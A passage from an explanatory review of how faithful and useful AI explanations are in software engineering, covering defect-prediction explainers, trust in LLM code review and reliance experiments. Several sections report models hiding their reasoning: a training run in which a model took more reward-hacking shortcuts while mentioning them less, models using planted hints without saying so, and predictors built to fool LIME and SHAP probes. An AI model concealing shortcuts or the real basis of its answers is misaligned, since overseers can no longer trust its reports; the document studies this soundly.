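BreakDown ranks size first and the other two methods rank the fixes first, though the arithmetic is correct in all three. The rankings differ because size and the fixes add more risk together than they do separately, and each method divides that extra risk differently. A developer who sees only "size: 40" would probably not know that another method would have ranked the fixes first.

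This happens with real defect predictors too. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to predictions for Java projects such as ActiveMQ, Camel and Hive. It used three measures from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna and colleagues. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features that push the risk in the same direction in both explanations.

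In one of their examples, the top three features were

- total lines, maximum paths through a method and average paths, according to LIME
- total lines, deleted lines and maximum paths, according to SHAP.

LIME and SHAP share two of their top three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only total lines has the same position on both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Both methods show the two shared features raising the risk, so sign agreement is 2/3. Average paths is third on LIME's list but fourth on SHAP's, with the opposite sign.

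Across the projects, LIME and BreakDown disagreed most, while SHAP and BreakDown agreed most. Roy and colleagues think this is because SHAP and BreakDown, unlike LIME, assign credits that have to add up to the prediction. Methods disagreed about rank much more often than about sign, which is a practical problem if developers start their inspection with the top item. *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (2022), an earlier paper by Roy, Laberge and colleagues, is about such disagreements.

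Their solution, XMENTOR, is a code editor plugin that merges the three explanations into one. It looks for features that the methods place at the same rank with the same sign, and relaxes these rules if too few features qualify. In their own demonstration with seven features, the merged top five includes one to which both LIME and BreakDown assigned no effect, which shows the weakness of this approach. Majority voting also favours SHAP and BreakDown, which tend to agree because they share an assumption, so the winning answer isn't necessarily the most faithful one. Developers can at least see the disagreement, because the plugin lets them open the separate explanations.

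### Different runs and different models

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so its explanation can change between runs on the same file and model. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested LIME, a tuned version of it and BreakDown on 32 releases of nine open-source Java projects. They regenerated the explanations and judged them reliable. Variation between runs is probably the easiest problem to fix, because a tool can use more copies or average several runs. Using the same random seed each time would also remove the variation, but only by making the tool repeat one arbitrary explanation.

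In *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021) used the same 32 releases but changed the model. For files that both the old and new models flagged as buggy, they counted how many of the top ten features stayed in the explanation.

| What changed | Features shared with LIME | Features shared with BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing of buggy and clean files in the training data | 61% | 71% |
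| Type of model | 56% | 64% |
| Past version of the project used for training | 52% | 59% |
| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the researchers had only 22 to 27 features left after removing redundant measurements. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 25 features would share four on average, or 40%, so the 48% in the last row is not far above chance. A logistic regression and a decision tree both flagged one file in ActiveMQ, a messaging system, but LIME's explanations of the two models shared only two of ten features.

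Shin and colleagues also measured how far features moved in the ranking, counting a feature that dropped out as a move of ten places. After rebalancing, LIME's features moved an average of 5.3 places. They interpreted this as half of the features having a different rank, but most of the average comes from features that dropped out. The features that stayed moved about two places on average.

They conclude that LIME and BreakDown are unreliable. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because two models can flag the same file for different reasons. If a decision tree relies on the number of authors and a logistic regression relies on file length, faithful explanations should differ. The result is still troubling for users, whether the disagreement comes from the models or the explanation methods. The explanation they see may depend on how someone prepared the training data, which has nothing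 to do with the file under review.

### Stable explanations that are still wrong

An explanation can stay the same from run to run, and even match another method's, without identifying what determined the prediction. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that detects the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP rely on and gives innocuous predictions for them, so the explanation hides the feature that decides real cases. A defence called STEALTH queries the model too few times for it to detect the test. Companies have little reason to build a deceptive defect predictor, but a model not designed to deceive may also behave differently on unrealistic files.

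Shin and colleagues also checked whether explanations identified the cause of a bug, which is easy to confuse with whether they were faithful to the model. They took 90 files that a model had correctly flagged, ten from each project, and compared the explanations with the bug reports and fixes. None of the explanations matched the cause of the bug. The ActiveMQ file, for instance, had a wrongly used variable and a wrong condition, while LIME listed measurements such as the number of changes to the file. A model given only such measurements has no information about a wrong variable, so its explanation could be perfectly faithful and still not help anyone find the bug.

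Researchers can test an explanation method's faithfulness by adding something to the input that they know has no effect and checking that it gets almost no credit. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, apply this test to FeatureSHAP, which adapts Shapley values to language models. FeatureSHAP divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task and each constraint, runs the model with different parts missing and measures how much the output changes. The team inserted irrelevant parts and kept only cases in which the output stayed the same. FeatureSHAP did better on this test than random scores, a language model's own attributions and methods that score each word fragment.

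This is good evidence that FeatureSHAP ignores some irrelevant features, but weaker evidence that it ranks the relevant ones correctly. The tasks were writing and summarising code, so the results may not carry over to defect prediction.

FeatureSHAP could still help people notice errors. If it gives a constraint almost no credit, the model may have ignored the constraint and the code could be wrong, or the code may meet the constraint anyway. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. A developer can test the code against the constraint to find out which is true.

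### Why one explanation can't reveal the problem

A developer normally sees one explanation from a single run of one method. A faithful method could produce the same bar chart as any of the failures described below.

| Failure | What it would take to notice |
|---|---|
| The explanation varies between runs | Run the same method again on the same file and model |
| Methods disagree | Run a second method on the same prediction |
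| The explanation is unfaithful | Change the listed features and see whether the prediction changes as expected |

Experience with the code isn't enough to judge whether an explanation describes the model correctly. A developer who knows that large files in a project tend to have bugs may find "size" a convincing explanation without knowing whether the model used it for this prediction. Several methods can also agree and still be wrong if they share an error, such as relying on the same unrealistic inputs.

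The tool's developers could run these checks in advance and warn users about unstable explanations. It is less clear whether these warnings would help users calibrate their trust, because the stability of an explanation does not establish whether the prediction is right.

### Better samples, rules and readable models

PyExplainer, which Pornprasit and colleagues published in 2021, creates artificial inputs by combining and modifying real code changes that resemble the one being explained, whereas LIME varies features at random. It then looks for rules that separate risky changes from safe ones. On two open-source projects, its artificial inputs were more similar to the change being explained than LIME's, and its local model approximated the predictor more accurately. The greater similarity should make absurd inputs less of a problem, but the rules still come from an approximation of the predictor.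 Researchers who later checked explanations from PyExplainer and LIME by hand found inconsistencies and anomalies.

Rules also come closer to the actionable warnings that Google's developers wanted. A rule such as "over 200 changed lines and only one reviewer" at least suggests splitting the change or adding a reviewer. However, developers can't always use a rule that predicts bugs to prevent them. At Meta, for example, more reviewers were linked to higher risk scores.

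Another approach is to point to suspicious lines. LINE-DP, which Shin and colleagues describe, trains a predictor on the words in the code, uses LIME to find the words that raise the predicted risk, and flags the lines that contain them. A developer can read those lines and may find the bug even if the highlighting is not entirely faithful to the predictor.

The most direct solution is to use a model simple enough to read, such as Google's rule, a short formula, or a small decision tree. Such a model needs no separate explanation method, whose output could vary between runs or misrepresent the model.

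Simpler models often lose little accuracy. Lewis and Ou cite research by Rahman and colleagues in which counting bug fixes worked almost as well as algorithms that need much more computation. *Bug Prediction*, a survey of the field, cites an analysis of published results by Shepperd and colleagues, in which the choice of model explained very little of the variation in accuracy, while the research group explained 30%. This suggests that differences between models in individual papers deserve some scepticism.

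Newer language models may have widened the gap between opaque and readable models, but Meta's language model was much better than its logistic regression only when the company held back a small share of changes. A readable model therefore looks like a good choice when a team can check many changes, but a weaker one when it can check only a few.

Readability doesn't make the reasons unique, since Meta could swap the inputs to its logistic regression without losing accuracy.

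### What practitioners like and what they decide

Practitioners' opinions of these methods are much more favourable than the technical results. In surveys by Jiarpakdee and colleagues, respondents ranked LIME and BreakDown as the top two methods for usefulness, quality and insight, and 65% agreed that such methods could explain why a file was flagged in one version but not in the previous one. Explanations from both methods changed greatly in Shin and colleagues' tests, but respondents could not see that from the examples.

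XMENTOR also did well in a survey. Of 42 participants, 37 installed it, and 34 of those agreed that the merged explanation increased their trust. But the questionnaire had already shown them examples of conflicting explanations and described how XMENTOR resolves them, so they could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions, not the accuracy of decisions. They also had GPT-5 rate the explanations, and XMENTOR scored nearly the same as SHAP, slightly higher for completeness and relevance and slightly lower for clarity. Rating how an explanation reads can't establish whether it is faithful to the model. The 37 professionals who assessed FeatureSHAP also reported more confidence and better support for decisions, which is encouraging but doesn't measure their decisions.

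Developers' beliefs about defects are not always accurate. Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, tested ten common beliefs on more than 300,000 changes in open-source projects. Some had support throughout the data, such as the belief that changes that add and remove more lines are more likely to contain bugs. Others had support in only a small part of it. An explanation that repeats one of these weakly supported beliefs could seem right to developers and still be misleading.

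In a thesis by Saud (2025), *Evaluating SHAP-based explanations for defect predictions In software engineering*, eleven developers worked through realistic defect scenarios with and without SHAP explanations of a predictor's output. With the explanations, their decisions were 10.6 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.016), and they were more confident and no less efficient. In separate interviews with 12 developers and nine managers, developers valued the technical detail much more than managers did.

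This is better evidence than a questionnaire, though with 11 people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 points. An average gain in accuracy also doesn't show that developers got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time, and a developer follows a random 82% of its predictions and does the opposite on the rest. That developer makes the right decision about 69% of the time. If explanations persuade the developer to follow every prediction, accuracy rises about 11 points to 80%, but the developer now accepts every error. A researcher would have to compare developers' decisions when the predictor was right with their decisions when it was wrong to rule this out.

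## AI code review with three levels of explanation

An AI code reviewer can recommend accepting or rejecting a change and explain why, which gives a developer more information than a risk score. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how much explanation people should see. They recorded how much participants said they trusted the tool and how often they agreed with it, and found that the version people trusted most wasn't the one they agreed with most.

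### The experiment

Gao and colleagues took nine pull requests, or proposed code changes, from a public collection of basic Python algorithms. Each changed fewer than 55 lines. The project's maintainers had accepted four and rejected five. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reviewed each change in two steps.

1. It read the changed code, wrote five to ten comments and recommended accepting or rejecting the change.
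2. In a second request, it explained each comment further and marked the code that the comment referred to.

Each participant judged three changes with only the recommendation, three with the recommendation and the comments, and three with the second-step explanations as well, which appeared when the participant hovered over highlighted code. After each set of three, participants filled in a trust questionnaire.

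| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average text per change | None | 320 words | 793 words |
| Mean trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68 of 102 (66.67%) | 91 of 102 (89.22%) | 79 of 102 (77.45%) |
| Mean time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Median time per change | 132 seconds | 124 seconds | 130 seconds |

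The 34 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned $7 an hour. All had some programming experience and knew Python, but only eight listed their job as professional software engineer. Another eight were full-stack, frontend or backend developers, and most of the others were students or picked "Other". None had a stake in the code. The fastest participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes 10 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read nine code changes, but the analysis still includes everyone.

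Trust (p = 0.0006) and agreement (p = 0.0003) differed significantly across the three levels, but time did not (p = 0.57). Gao and colleagues then compared the levels in pairs and corrected for the three comparisons. After correction, trust differed significantly only between the recommendation alone and the fullest version (p = 0.00015), and agreement only between the recommendation alone and the version with comments (p = 0.00024).

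People trusted one of the two versions with explanations more but agreed with the other more often. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.28 for trust, p = 0.063 for agreement), so both could be due to chance.

A programming mistake makes the comparison even less reliable. The web application shuffled the sets of changes by sorting them with random comparisons, which makes some orders more likely than others. As a result, some changes appeared too often with one level of explanation and too rarely with another. If an obviously bad change had appeared mostly with comments, agreement at that level would have looked high whatever the comments said. Each person still saw one easy, one medium and one hard change at every level, which limits the effect of the mistake. Gao and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could repeat the analysis and adjust for each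 change.

The study also used GPT-4o, which was about a year old when the study ran in May 2025. Several generations of models had replaced it by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. A newer model would probably write better comments, which might change how often people agree with it but wouldn't necessarily change how they react to long explanations.

### Did fuller explanations make people more careful?

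Gao and colleagues suggest that inline explanations gave people more to object to, so they examined the AI's recommendations more closely and overrode them more often. They call this a hypothesis for future testing. They are less cautious when advising tool designers, stating that detailed explanations encouraged people to scrutinise the recommendations.

The best evidence for this is the reasons participants gave for their decisions. They had to justify each of the 306 decisions in a text box, mainly because some people in a pilot study had rushed. Most wrote about the code, especially how readable it was and whether it worked. Only 20 of the coded reasons mentioned the AI's recommendation. Of these, 11 were given with inline explanations, nine with comments and none with the recommendation alone. All the participants who wrote that they disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or were unsure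 of it, had the inline explanations.

This fits the hypothesis, but it can involve at most 11 of the 102 decisions at that level. In one of these cases, a participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, and wrote, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it." The participant had clearly read the explanation with some care, but the decision was wrong by the study's standard, because all nine AI recommendations matched what the project's maintainers had decided.

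Review times are harder to explain by closer scrutiny. The inline explanations added 473 words per change, which would take about two minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. But people spent only 19 seconds longer on average than with comments alone, and the medians differ by six seconds. Most participants can't have read all the extra text unless they skipped something else. Gao and colleagues say the highlighted code may have drawn attention away from the comments. They didn't report how often people opened the inline explanations, so the data don't show whether the explanations led people to review more closely or distracted them.

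Scrutiny also can't explain the whole pattern, because agreement was lowest when people had no explanation to scrutinise. Explaining it takes a second effect, in which a few comments persuade people and further detail makes them less likely to agree. That may be true, but with only three levels of explanation, two opposing effects can fit almost any result.

No group reviewed the code without AI advice, so it is unclear how much the bare recommendation influenced participants. Those who agreed with it might have reached the same decision by themselves. The comments could have raised agreement by pointing out real faults that participants had missed, in which case they helped people review the code and didn't just make them more compliant.

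### What happens when the advice is wrong

Every disagreement in this experiment counts as underreliance, because the advice was always right. People rejected 33% of the recommendations that came without explanations, 11% of those with comments and 23% of those with both comments and inline explanations. The maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard, since a project can turn down a change for reasons that aren't visible in the code. But if they are roughly right, adding inline explanations to the comments either made decisions worse or had no effect.

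The experiment provides no data on overreliance. In the table below, the first row is measured, and the others are invented to show two ways people might respond to wrong advice.

| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (measured) | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Wrong advice followed, if inline explanations expose errors | 60% | 80% | 40% |
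| Discrimination in that case | 7 points | 9 points | 37 points |
| Wrong advice followed, if inline explanations distract | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Discrimination in that case | 7 points | 9 points | 2 points |

Gao and colleagues found 77% agreement, which could come from people who had become either much better or slightly worse at spotting errors.

Even the better outcome might not justify the longer explanations. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 changes, people who see comments alone would follow about 71 of the right recommendations and reject four of the wrong ones, making 75 good decisions. With inline explanations that expose errors, they would follow 62 of the right ones and reject 12 of the wrong ones, making 74. The longer explanations would be worth having if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, for example because a serious bug gets through.

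Gao and colleagues propose a 2×3 design to find out which outcome is real, crossing two kinds of recommendation (correct and flawed) with the three levels of explanation (none, comments only, and comments with inline explanations). Researchers could then calculate discrimination for each level. If fuller explanations prompt useful scrutiny, people should follow flawed advice much less often at the fullest level, while following correct advice nearly as often. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on other tasks.

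Such a study would need about three times as many participants as Gao and colleagues had. If people follow about half of the flawed recommendations, it would take roughly 160 decisions for each of the six combinations to detect a 20-point difference in discrimination between the two versions with explanations, with the usual 80% power. That requires a little over 100 people judging nine changes each, and more if each person's decisions tend to resemble one another.

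### What the trust questionnaire measured

Gao and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire by Hoffman and others. Participants rated seven statements about each version of the tool, including that it works well, that its outputs are predictable and that it does the task better than a novice. The trust score is the average of the seven ratings.

A higher score is not always better. One statement ends "I can count on it to be correct all the time," and no current code reviewer is reliable enough to justify full agreement with that. A discerning user like Omar in the earlier example should disagree with it.

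The answers may also reflect a general liking for the fuller version. On average, people rated it highest on all seven statements, even the one about working quickly, although GPT-4o had written all the reviews in advance. The difference in speed ratings wasn't significant (p = 0.11), but people also rated the fuller version as significantly more reliable, although every version gave the same correct recommendations. The ratings therefore rose because of how the tool presented its advice. Everyone used all three versions, so participants could easily see which one had the most features.

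The original questionnaire has an eighth statement, "I am wary of the AI", and agreeing with it lowers the trust score. Gao and colleagues left it out because Perrig and others had found that the remaining statements fit together better without it, with one measure of fit rising from 0.983 to 0.995, where 1 is perfect. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to get a consistent scale, and statements worded in the opposite direction often confuse people who are answering quickly.

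However, the statement about wariness may have fitted badly with the others because wariness isn't simply the opposite of trust. A developer can be confident in a tool and still watch for its mistakes, which is close to what calibrated trust requires. The remaining statements are all favourable to the tool, so anyone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will appear trusting.

Participants also filled in the questionnaire only once for every three changes, so the score can't show whether they trusted some recommendations more than others. Researchers would have to ask about each recommendation separately, as Aktas and Yilmaz did at Softtech, even if they added wrong recommendations to the study. Hoffman and others also advise measuring trust repeatedly over a longer period because people learn from a tool's mistakes, but participants in this study didn't learn of any.

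### Why a language model's reasons are different

LIME calculates an explanation by probing a model, and Integrated Gradients by tracing the model's arithmetic. When a language model explains its own recommendation, it generates the explanation like any other text, one piece at a time, according to what is likely to come next.

The order in which it writes matters. Let x be the code change, y the recommendation and r the written reason. If the model recommends first and explains afterwards, it draws

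y from P(y | x), then r from P(r | x, y).

The reason can't have influenced the recommendation, because it didn't exist yet. The model is only looking for text that plausibly follows from the code and the verdict. If it writes the reason first, it draws

r from P(r | x), then y from P(y | x, r).

Now the reason can influence the recommendation, but it might not. The model may have already been going to output "reject" before it generated any reasons, and then generated reasons that fit.

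Gao and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for comments before its recommendation, and they acknowledge that this order doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The inline explanations came from a second request, after the model had made its recommendation. For each comment, the model had to state how much that comment had affected the decision to accept or reject, but they didn't measure that effect. They describe the highlighted code as what most strongly influenced the AI's decision, but it would be safer to call it the code that GPT-4o named when asked.

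In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They also note that models tend to agree with users, so an explanation may match what a reader already believes.

### How faithful the reasons are

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises tests of faithfulness in which researchers planted a hint that led a model to a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. Models often used the hints without mentioning them, and later models that write out their reasoning before answering also rarely mentioned the hints they used.

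Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. Shortcuts here are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The model then wrote about shortcuts much less, but it didn't take fewer of them.

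Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to such tricks became 61% less frequent, while signs of the tricks increased by 26%. The share of tricks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, and it concerned the model's working notes, not explanations written for a user. It doesn't measure how often an AI code reviewer's comments are unfaithful. It does show that a model's behaviour can get worse while its written reasons look better, so somebody who read only the reasons would have thought the model was improving.

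Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says it rejected a change because the code doesn't handle empty lists, it should be more willing to accept a nearly identical change that does. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. The score is

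gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a 30% gain. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how that model decided.

Most of that gain didn't require the model to have any information about itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the predictions were nearly as good. Among the GPT-5 models, for instance, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The difference was consistent across all five families of models, but it was small, so it is only weak evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument that a model has no access to the process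 behind its answers.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning every predicting model got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

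Small models had the highest rates of misleading explanations, but a bigger or newer model isn't reliably more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their answer and found that the edits worked more often for larger models, by about 12 percentage points per doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models, but no clear one among commercial models. Neither study covered code review, where an explanation has several comments, each of which could be faithful or not.

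### Reasons that a reviewer can check

If the reader can check a written reason against the code, it may matter less whether the reason is faithful. Suppose an AI reviewer recommends rejecting a change to a function that averages a list of numbers and gives these invented reasons.

| Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The function crashes when the list is empty | Run it on an empty list |
| The new version calculates the sum twice | Read the code |
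| The crash was the main reason for recommending rejection | The code can't settle this |

If the function does crash, the developer has found a bug, whether or not it had anything to do with the recommendation. The last reason is about the model, so its value depends entirely on its faithfulness. In the experiment, the comments were mostly about the code. The inline explanations pointed to particular lines, which makes checking easier, but also included statements about what had affected the decision, which no participant could check.

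Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of its reasoning. They also write in the same paper that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right for a developer who wants to predict what the tool will do with the next change, but a developer who has confirmed a stated reason by running the code can safely act on it even if it doesn't reflect how the tool reached its conclusion.

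Checking is worthwhile because models make claims that are plainly false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between short profiles and name what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A reader could have caught these errors by looking at the profile. Rastogi also tested whether adding facts that really were missing would change the models' choices. In the largest run, it did so more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but the result didn't hold up in a second group of models. The false complaints were much easier to detect than complaints that didn't reflect the model's actual reasons.

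An AI reviewer can make eight accurate comments about naming and documentation but miss the one line that loses data and recommend accepting the change. Like links from a design diagram to its requirements, comments help people check what the tool included but not what it left out. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tests for this problem by giving a model code with a known bug and using GPT-4o to check whether the model's written reasons describe that bug, are too vague to tell, or don't mention it. Because GPT-4o does the checking, a person should also read a sample of its judgements.

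Reviewers may also not spend the time needed to check the comments. At 240 words a minute, the average set of comments in Gao and colleagues' experiment takes 80 seconds to read. That leaves a little over a minute of the average review to read the code, test the claims and make a decision. The code changes in the experiment were short and made sense without other files. In a large commercial system, a comment such as "this breaks the payment module" could take an hour to verify, and a developer with other work to do may believe it without checking.

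## Experiments that compare reliance on correct and incorrect advice

To learn what explanations do when advice is wrong, researchers give people a mix of correct and incorrect advice, with and without explanations, and record what they decide. Gao and colleagues' code review experiment couldn't show this because all its advice was correct. A few studies have used this method with software tasks, and many more have used it with general tasks such as judging reviews or solving mazes.

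### What the design can measure

The experimenter knows which advice is right and the participants don't, so the experimenter can use their decisions to measure overreliance, underreliance and how well they tell right advice from wrong. A good experiment also has a group that gets no advice, since people sometimes agree with a tool only because they reached the same answer themselves. For example, someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will agree with the tool half the time.

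The no-advice group also lets researchers compare people's accuracy with and without the tool. They use the term "complementary performance" when a person with the tool does better than either the person or the tool alone.

In this invented example, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a tool that is right on 80 of them. Without the tool, they would get 65 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
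|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points |
| Right decisions | 68 | 74 |

Explanations raise agreement by ten points whether the advice is right or wrong. People are no better at telling the two apart, but they make six more right decisions. If a tool is right with probability a, and people follow a share r of its right advice and w of its wrong advice, their accuracy is

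a × r + (1 − a)(1 − w).

Raising both r and w by δ changes accuracy by δ(2a − 1), which is positive if the tool is right more than half the time. The people in the example would do even better by always following the tool, which would give them 80 right decisions.

### Program repairs with a debugging log

Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) used both correct and incorrect advice in a software task in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*. Their tool, AutoSD, proposes patches for bugs by imitating how developers debug. A language model guesses the cause of a bug and writes an experiment to test the guess, such as printing a variable at a certain line. A debugger runs the experiment, and the model compares the result with its guess. After up to three rounds, the model writes a patch, and the log of these steps serves as the explanation.

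Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged six patches, three of them with the log. The study used 12 patches, six for real bugs and six for bugs planted in short programs. Each patch made a failing test pass, but four were wrong.

With the log, people judged seven of the patches more accurately, including both wrong patches for real bugs, and two less accurately. Review times did not differ significantly. These results are encouraging, but only about five people judged each patch with the log and five without it, and a seven-to-two split could easily be chance (sign test, p = 0.18). Of the two patches judged less accurately, one was correct, and the log made people too cautious about it. The other was for a planted bug, and those who answered wrongly had accepted the model's reasoning with little scrutiny.

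One of the wrong patches came with a poor log. The model had set the debugger to pause at a line that the test never reached, so the debugger returned no useful information, and the model ended up attributing the failure to the test. Only 16% of participants found this log helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have counted it as a failure, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't.

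The logs contain results from running the code, which seems to matter. AutoSD can signal that it has finished debugging, and repairs with that signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass all the tests. When Kang and colleagues had the model make up the debugger's results instead, repairs with the signal were 11 points less likely to pass.

### Highlighting code that may need changing

A tool can also mark the doubtful parts of its output without giving reasons. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark in code written by OpenAI's Codex model. One highlights each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model gave a low probability. This marks places where the model had several options, but the choice is often harmless, such as what to name a new variable.

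The other one highlights tokens that programmers are likely to change. The researchers had six people correct each piece of code and highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had edited, so the highlights came close to marking exactly where the code needed correcting. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet, perhaps from records of how programmers changed earlier suggestions.

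Thirty programmers at a large technology company then completed three short Python tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had up to ten minutes for each.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
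| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

People finished significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with highlights on tokens the model had given a low probability. They were also faster than people with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant (p = 0.145). Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit on any measure.

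Every piece of code contained errors, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would make people doubt code that was entirely correct. Highlights might also make people less careful with unmarked code. In one task, the highlights marked only a surplus "0". Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in a rare case that the tests didn't cover. People left more of the unmarked code unchanged when likely edits were highlighted, but most of that code needed no change, so this isn't evidence of carelessness.

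### Agreement with right and wrong advice

The general experiments are larger, and the best known is by Bansal and colleagues. They noticed that eight earlier studies seemed to favour explanations, but in each one the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, which scored 87.0% by itself. As in the invented example, anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results.

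The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned more for accuracy and learned after each review whether they had been right.

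On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. In the other two tasks, people and the AI together also did better than either alone. Explanations again brought no significant gain, because they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and explanations written by a person did no better.

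Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to ignore it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low, which could also be done with Softtech's issue assignments. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

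### Thinking before seeing the advice

People may fail to benefit from explanations because they don't think about them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions" meant to make people think. In the first, people had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

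The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often people chose correctly. The first row is an estimate calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the advice was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
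| Right choice when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On these figures, forcing functions raised discrimination from about 8 points to 19, mainly by making people less willing to follow wrong advice. They hardly changed overall accuracy, because people also benefited less from correct advice. People who received wrong advice still did much worse than people who received none. Some of the improvement in discrimination may have come from people who never clicked to see the suggestion.

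When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could therefore have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but few did. This fits the earlier evidence from design diagrams that omissions are hard to notice.

Participants who trusted and liked their version more tended to do worse when the advice was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it compares ways of presenting explained advice but can't show what the explanations added.

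### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) respond to the discouraging results of Bansal's group. They argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking the AI's advice is worth the effort. Checking a written argument about a logic question takes about as much work as answering the question, so many people don't bother. On this view, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

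The break-even formula for Ericsson's bug routing can roughly model this choice if checking replaces asking a person. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and following a wrong estimate wastes an hour. A check that catches every error then saves 12 minutes on average. People should accept the estimate unchecked if checking means spending 30 minutes redoing it, but they should check it if an explanation cuts that time to five minutes.

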